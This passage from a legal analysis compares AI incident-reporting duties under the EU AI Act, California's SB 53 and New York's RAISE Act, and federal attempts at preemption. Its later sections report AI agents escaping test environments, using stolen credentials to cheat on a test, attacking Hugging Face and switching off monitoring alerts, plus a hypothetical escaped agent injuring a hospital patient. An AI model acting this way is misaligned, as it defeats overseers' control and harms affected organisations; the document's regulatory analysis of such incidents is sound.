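Providers must still write a monitoring plan, but the EU will no longer prescribe its format. The original Article 72(3) called for a binding template by 2 February 2026, which would have listed the elements every plan must contain. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council argue that dropping the template lets providers design monitoring to suit their organisation.

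This is reasonable, because a credit-scoring model and an exam-marking tool fail in different ways. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans, and they can no longer use a simple checklist to catch a provider that writes a thin plan.

Providers that want to start earlier can use guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* summarises the agency's guides on monitoring plans and incident reports. The monitoring guide recommends turning data from the system into indicators, recording them and setting automatic alerts for unusual changes. For example, a recruitment company could track what share of applicants in each age group its tool recommends, and investigate if the share for one group suddenly falls. Alongside this continuous monitoring, the guide recommends regular tests of performance and accuracy, basic training for supervisors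 and a contingency plan. The Spanish guides do not bind authorities elsewhere, and the Commission's template may differ from them.

#### Reports to the AI Office

Under the new Article 75(1a), providers report incidents involving systems under the AI Office's supervision to that office, and the time limits in Article 73 still apply. If a provider's tool causes harm in several countries, reporting to one office should be simpler than reporting to several national authorities.

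The amendment also changes which national authority is told about an incident. Under the ordinary rule, the provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the amendment, the AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland sells a tool that discriminates against applicants in Spain, the office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not expressly require it to inform the Spanish one.

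The Spanish authorities may still find out, because Article 73 requires whoever receives a report about fundamental rights to inform the national bodies that protect those rights. This rule applies to the AI Office with the necessary adaptations. The office could also share the report voluntarily. But for other kinds of harm, the country where people were hurt has a weaker claim to the information than before.

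#### Machinery and other products

Because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, Articles 72 and 73 will not apply directly to AI in machinery, such as a safety system that stops an industrial robot when a worker comes too close. The Commission will instead write equivalent rules for machinery through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, or four if either asks for an extension. If the Commission is late or either body objects, machinery could be left without an AI-specific reporting duty after August 2028.

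Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly to the other products in Section B either, such as cars and aircraft. They still apply to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as toys and lifts. The Commission's new power to relax duties that overlap with product law covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to remove monitoring or incident reporting.

### The incident guidance is still a draft

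The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) on 26 September, nearly eight weeks late, and accepted comments on the draft and an accompanying report form until 7 November. The draft describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns.

The Commission had not published the final guidance when the Omnibus became law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and there is no sign that the Commission has finished it since. By contrast, the Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk in November 2025, three months after the reporting duty for those models began.

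The Commission now has time to address criticism of the draft. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that it assumes one system causes one incident. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and drove up prices without any agreement between the sellers, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems amplified a sudden fall in share prices.

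The fuel-pricing and share-trading cases show that interacting systems can cause harm, but they are not good examples of gaps in the guidance. Annex III does not list either use as high-risk, so better guidance would not make such events reportable. The other example, false data spreading through AI systems that control a power grid, is more relevant because Annex III covers critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, so it could cover a failure that several systems produce together. The guidance needs to clarify which provider must report such a failure, since each could plausibly blame another's system.

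Fernández Ashman and colleagues also expected the guidelines to become binding in August 2026. Commission guidance does not bind companies or courts the way Article 73 does, but national authorities are likely to follow it. The final text will matter most for fundamental rights, where the draft would limit reporting to serious violations that affect many people.

### Which other reporting duties apply in the meantime?

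Several EU laws already require companies to report certain failures, whether or not AI caused them. The table lists the main ones. The newest of these duties start on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products and software.

| EU law | Who reports | What they report | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation | Device manufacturers | Deaths, serious deterioration in health and serious public health threats | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity |
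| General Product Safety Regulation | Mainly manufacturers of consumer products | Accidents that cause death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, where feasible |
| NIS2 Directive, through national law | Essential and important organisations, such as energy companies and hospitals | Cybersecurity incidents with a significant effect on their services | 24 hours |
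| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms | Major IT incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 24 hours |

Existing law covers AI in medical devices best. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer may already have to report the death under device law. Device manufacturers must also run post-market surveillance, so the delay to Article 72 affects them relatively little.

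Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. Even on a broad reading, Article 55 would not replace Article 73. It binds only the model's provider, which may never learn how an employer's recruitment tool treated applicants, and many high-risk systems do not use a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

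The biggest gap concerns discrimination and other infringements of fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool rejects every applicant with a foreign-sounding name, none of the laws in the table normally requires anyone to report it, although the organisation responsible for the data may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours if the tool leaks applicants' CVs. The rejected applicants can sue or complain, but first they would have to suspect that a program had treated them unfairly, which is difficult when each sees only their own rejection.

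## What must developers report under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and from when?

Since 1 January 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models have had to report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days of discovering them. From 1 January 2027, they must report the same kinds of incident to New York within 72 hours. In each state, the duty and the attorney general's power to seek penalties start on the same day, whereas the EU left a year between the start of its duties and the start of its fines.

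Both laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that they probably exclude most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws.

### Who must report in California, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk.

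A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
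- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

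These definitions leave out some serious events. If hackers steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer normally doesn't have to report the theft to California, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious theft within five days. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting threshold as high because only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise meet it, but this omits deception, the one category that requires no actual harm.

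SB 53 largely avoids the EU's dispute about models under test, because it covers a developer from the start of training and requires the report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could still argue that a partly trained model is not yet a frontier model if its training has not passed 10²⁶ operations.

#### Deadlines and recipients

Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. Its page for the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and the information about internal use. The developer may amend the report later but, unlike signatories of the EU's Code, does not have to send regular updates or a final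 report.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law does not define "discovering", so the 15-day period could start when a developer first suspects an incident or when it confirms one.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. For example, a company that lets an unreleased model write code for its security systems might assess whether the model could disable them. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

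The public cannot obtain incident reports or these summaries through a records request. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines information about incidents.

#### Monitoring and penalties

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It has no detailed post-market monitoring duty like the EU's, so how closely a company monitors its models depends mostly on what it has promised in its framework, and a vague framework is easier to comply with.

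A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with a turnover of hundreds of billions, that is far less than the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, and the publicity would probably do more harm than the penalty.

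### How New York rewrote its law before it took effect

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that lawmakers would replace most of it. New York governors often use such changes, known as "chapter amendments", as an alternative to a veto (New York Law Journal, 2025).

The replacement text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It passed the Assembly on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It changes the starting date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to 1 January 2027.

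The ninetieth day was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so the original version may technically have been in force for about a week. There were no known consequences.

The amended RAISE Act copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word. It applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The main differences in reporting and penalties are below.

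| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time limit for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
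| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

A large developer that failed to report five incidents could owe up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. New York's attorney general brings cases under the RAISE Act, which gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

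New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the new office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and gives three contacts for official inquiries. Developers must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. After a hearing, the office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that does not file.

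#### What the amendments removed and added

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final RAISE Act "narrower and less punitive" than the version the legislature passed. It omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts, and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Without audits, New York will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it. California's SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers, so a New York law modelled on it could easily have kept those protections.

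Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act, and talks seemed to have stalled before legislative leaders strengthened her proposal, City & State New York (2025) reported. The 72-hour deadline was one of lawmakers' main gains. The supervising office may matter more, because it can write rules, including rules that require further information after an incident. Cal OES has no such general power under SB 53.

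#### Did federal pressure cause the changes?

There is no good evidence that President Trump's executive order against state AI laws led New York to soften the RAISE Act, although he signed the order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the Act. Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The New York Law Journal attributes the softening to technology companies and other interested parties, who had pressed their views on the governor.

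Matching California's definitions weakens the complaint that companies face a different AI law in every state, and Hochul may have had this in mind. If she was trying to satisfy Washington, though, she did not go very far. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls the result another unique state standard, in tension with the administration's policy, and the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California.

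### The same incident in December and January

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased frontier model. An agent running on the model escapes, enters the network of a hospital in Buffalo, New York, and shuts down equipment, injuring a patient. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer's engineers learn from logs that the agent was probably responsible, and they confirm it on Friday. Under both states' laws, this is a loss of control that causes bodily injury.

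The table shows the deadlines if that Monday is 7 December 2026, and if it is 11 January 2027.

| Who must be told | Logs found on 7 December 2026 | Logs found on 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 22 December, or 26 December if "discovering" means confirming | 26 January, or 30 January if "discovering" means confirming |
| New York's new office | No duty | 9 a.m. on 14 January |
| Police or another appropriate authority, if patients are still in imminent danger | 9 a.m. on 8 December | 9 a.m. on 12 January |

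The New York report would be due on Thursday, a day before the engineers were certain, because under the "reasonable belief" test a company can't delay its report until an internal investigation is over. Both states have the 24-hour rule, and a single notice to the right agency could plausibly satisfy both.

If the hospital were in Ohio and the developer had never built or run the model in New York, the RAISE Act would probably not apply. SB 53 has no similar clause limiting it to models with a link to California.

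The New York duty is less clear for an incident that spans the New Year, because the act has no transitional rule for this case. If the engineers found the logs on 30 December and confirmed the cause on 4 January, the developer could argue that the duty never arose, because it had a reasonable belief before the act took effect. A cautious company would report by 7 January, 72 hours after confirming the cause.

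If the developer's revenue were only $50 million, its reporting deadlines would be the same, but neither state could seek the penalties in the table of differences above.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

Both laws let a developer meet its state reporting duty by following a federal standard. In California, Cal OES must first adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The designated document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document does not have to require any report to California.

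A developer that wants to use the federal standard must then declare this to Cal OES. From that point, it complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it complies with the federal standard. Breaking the federal standard also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general could seek a penalty from a large developer even if the federal government did nothing. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against companies that opt in. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

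New York's clause works almost the same way, but a developer that uses it must send the state office a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as the original. California has no such requirement, so it might not see the reports unless the federal government shared them.

The states could also decide differently on the same federal standard. If a federal agency required reports within 10 days, California could accept this because it is stricter than its own 15-day deadline. New York would struggle to call it equivalent to its 72-hour deadline, and developers would have to keep reporting there separately. A federal deadline of 72 hours or less could satisfy both states.

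Each state decides whether to accept the federal standard and can change its mind, so this arrangement is not preemption. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The clause adds little, since the Supremacy Clause would have that effect anyway. But together with the rule that the rest of the act survives if a court strikes down one part, it shows that California wants to keep whatever federal law does not preempt. The RAISE Act has only the survival rule, but the result should be much the same.

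### The first year under SB 53

There is no public count of the critical safety incidents that developers have reported to California, and the first annual report from Cal OES is not due until January. Even then, the number may be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few incidents met the definition, that developers missed incidents or that they did not report them.

Much more is known about incidents that companies disclosed in other ways. After agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that the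 office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

OpenAI said in response to the subpoena that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its findings. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes the company as saying it looks forward to providing information.

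#### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Nobody is known to have been injured in the attack, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so deception is the remaining ground for requiring a report. OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to reach information that would help them cheat in a test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Breaking out of a test environment defeats the developer's controls, but it is debatable whether the agents did so by deceiving OpenAI. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

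A later disclosure seems closer to the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent hid its actions from OpenAI in this way, outside a test designed to provoke it, the company may well have had to tell Cal OES. Such a report would be confidential, so OpenAI may have made one without the public knowing.

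#### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escaped agents for weeks and learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. If the attack was a reportable incident, the 15-day period under SB 53's wording would have begun only then. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report, though it may be breaking its own safety framework.

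The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The attorney general would presumably not have needed subpoenas if OpenAI had already reported these cases in full under SB 53.

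OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also objected that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair point about the industry but not a defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own controls. No court has ruled on the allegations.

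The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. That choice makes sense because Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits. The older laws let him ask for both, whereas SB 53 offers only a civil penalty. He requests a penalty of just $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. But Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53, and the courts have yet to clarify what the reporting duty covers.

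Four campaign groups have brought a wider case. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two others, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, which helps explain why they also turned to unfair competition law. They cite, among other incidents, a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Such a report could waste investigators' time or harm an innocent person, but on its own it would not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

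#### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit that description. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024, but SB 53 did not exist then. Engadget presumably means SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed that year.

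On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting proposals, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, and let it order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

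None of this changes what developers must report today, because the legislature has to amend SB 53 first. CalMatters reported that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session. In September, Newsom also signed two laws on independent AI auditors, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws create standards and a registry for auditors but do not change the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the thresholds for covered models and developers.

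### Similar laws in other states

Illinois enacted a similar law, Senate Bill 315, in 2026. In September, CalMatters named Illinois and New York as the states with laws similar to SB 53. KTVU describes the Illinois law as the first in the US to require third-party safety auditors. New York had dropped that requirement from its own act. An outside auditor might find incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report, so Illinois could end up with a better check on developers than California or New York.

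## Can the President or a federal agency override state AI laws without Congress?

The President cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and no federal agency has displaced a state AI law so far. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, tells federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for ways to preempt their laws. A year later, SB 53 is still in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado replaced its main AI law in May 2026, after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it but before any court had ruled on the case.

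Only valid federal law can preempt state law, whether it is the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. An executive order that instructs the government's own staff does not qualify. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains that the order does not itself invalidate any state AI law. A developer that stopped reporting incidents to California because of the order could not use it as a defence if the state's attorney general sought a penalty.

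### What the order tells each agency to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) argues that state laws create 50 different sets of rules and push developers to build ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. It names only one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

| Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
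|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January, merged into another task force in the autumn |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Commerce Department: bar listed states from some broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | A notice in September left this for later |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): policy statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, apparently not final |
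| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently not started |

None of the published results names SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The order also asks White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

#### The task force

The Attorney General's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives a Justice Department task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy. The task force may argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

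The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, in Colorado, without waiting for the list of laws worth challenging that the Commerce Department was supposed to produce. Later in the year it supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a case against Minnesota's ban on services that turn pictures of real people into nude images. It filed only a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party. According to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right*, the department argued that Minnesota's ban also covers lawful conduct.

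Attorney General Todd Blanche has since merged the group into a Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The new task force focuses on foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. It could still sue a state, because it took over the old group's staff and open cases and also handles civil lawsuits that the department brings.

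One of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, said the department wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Suing California for requiring incident reports would be somewhat at odds with that aim.

#### The list of "onerous" laws

The funding threat and the FCC's task both depend on the Commerce Department's list. The list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. The second category is the part of the order closest to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it would cover them only if their reporting duties were unconstitutional.

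The list had not appeared by 24 April, six weeks after the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). In September the government had not yet specified which states would lose money over their AI laws, which suggests the list was still missing. Publishing the list would not void any law, since it would only express the department's opinion.

Two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, want the RAISE Act on the list. They argue in a letter that the act's reach makes New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

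The administration's reaction to Utah's HB 286 is a better guide to its views than its silence on SB 53. The bill would have required developers of large frontier models to publish safety plans and report certain incidents to the state. In a one-page memo sent in February 2026, the White House called the bill "unfixable" and declared itself "categorically opposed". The memo gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who also wants a national framework but thinks Congress should create it.

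#### The broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The order would make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which pay for activities such as training workers and helping people use telehealth. It would not affect the money for building networks.

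About $21 billion of the programme remains unspent. On 3 September the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs it, let states use some of this for a new round of construction and left other uses to "subsequent guidance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The next day, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that this guidance was not coming soon. At the end of the month, six senators from both parties asked the Commerce Department to move faster. New Hampshire, for example, received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for other purposes, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

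California has proportionally less to lose. Its original allocation was about $1.86 billion, and it has now accepted $1.4 billion for construction, so at most about $450 million depends on the missing guidance. For a state of its size, that would be a small amount to give up to keep SB 53.

The construction money came with its own conditions, which consumer advocates feared would in effect nullify California's net neutrality law, which bars internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. Neenan (2026) reported in November, in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, that the state took the money anyway and disputed the conditions. California might well respond the same way to a condition about AI.

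Another part of the order, which could reach further, directs every federal agency to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state not enacting a conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. Developers there would still have a legal duty to report, but the state would not punish a breach until the grant ended. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were likewise binding but carried no penalties between August 2025 and August 2026.

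#### The FCC's task

The FCC regulates telephone, radio, television and cable services. The order tells it to consider setting a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose, which would override any state law that conflicts with it. This is the part of the order that most directly targets the kind of duty SB 53 creates.

The FCC's 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. The wait for that list had already delayed the FCC's work in March, according to Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365’s Impact On AI Regulation* (2026). Once the list is published, the FCC only has to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a standard. A binding rule would probably take many more months and then face a legal challenge.

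### The FTC's argument about accuracy

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, it proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

The FTC argues that people generally expect accurate answers from AI, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may be deceiving them. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this is true even if the company does so to obey a state law.

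Suppose a lender's AI model predicts that applicants from one group are less likely to repay a loan, and the lender adjusts the predictions because state law forbids a discriminatory result. The FTC believes the adjusted prediction could mislead a bank employee who expects the most accurate one. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) concludes that a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

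This goes beyond the usual deception case, in which a company makes a false claim about its product. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* says the approach extends deception principles to how companies design and optimise their models.

Under the proposal, a company may also be able to avoid deceiving anyone by stating truthfully what its model aims to do, which undermines the preemption argument. If the lender can adjust its predictions as the state requires and tell users that it has done so, it can obey both laws. The FTC would then have to show that the state law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act, which is difficult when that purpose is to stop companies from misleading people.

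The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked the FTC in comments of 31 July to abandon the statement. It argues that the FTC failed to show how obeying a consumer protection law could deceive consumers, and that the agency has no authority to preempt state laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation jointly objected that the FTC would become an "arbiter" of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). The three groups also fear that vague wording would help officials put informal pressure on AI companies.

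EPIC's point about obeying the law is persuasive for ordinary users, who presumably do not expect a lender to break the law to make more accurate predictions. The FTC has a better case when a company advertises its system as unadjusted and then adjusts it, but the deception there is the false advertisement.

The public could comment on the FTC's proposed policy statement until 31 July. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) stresses that the statement was "not final" in July and could still change. It still appears to be only a proposal. A final version would tell companies when the FTC might sue them, but a policy statement does not have the force of law. A court would have to accept the FTC's theory in an actual case before it displaced any state law.

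The theory would hardly affect incident reporting anyway, because telling California that an agent escaped does not alter a model's output. A company is more likely to deceive people by advertising its strict controls while staying silent about incidents, which is roughly what California accuses OpenAI of doing.

### Would the other legal arguments defeat a duty to report incidents?

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the order relies on "faulty legal theories" and would mostly fail to stop states from regulating AI. Some of these theories are weaker than others, and some apply much better to Colorado's law than to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. No court has yet tested them against a duty to report AI incidents.

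#### Burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork Californians eat, so in practice the ban changed how they had to raise pigs in Iowa or North Carolina. They argued that a state may not regulate conduct beyond its borders like this. The farmers lost, and all nine justices rejected the idea that such effects on other states make a state law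 almost automatically invalid.

The justices disagreed about a different test, which courts use to decide whether a law's burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Most still accept that this test exists, so the Justice Department could try to use it.

SB 53 should pass both tests. It treats Californian developers the same as others, and many of the companies it affects have their headquarters in California. An incident report contains only a few facts, so also reporting the event to New York within 72 hours adds a small burden compared with rebuilding a farm. The states can also point to a clear local benefit, since their residents could be among those hurt.

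The order's complaint about regulation beyond state borders is stronger in one unusual case, because SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, is not limited to models with a link to the state. If California tried to punish a Texas company over an incident in Ohio, and the company had never offered its model in California, it could argue that *Ross* does not protect a law that directly regulates conduct with no connection to the state. A court would probably exempt that company and leave the rest of the law in force.

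xAI used the same clause against Colorado, where it has no offices. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports its objection that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. After *Ross*, that objection is unlikely to succeed without evidence of discrimination or an excessive burden.

#### Compelled speech

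The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. States that require incident reports are forcing companies to write something, so the First Amendment argument is at least relevant to reporting duties.

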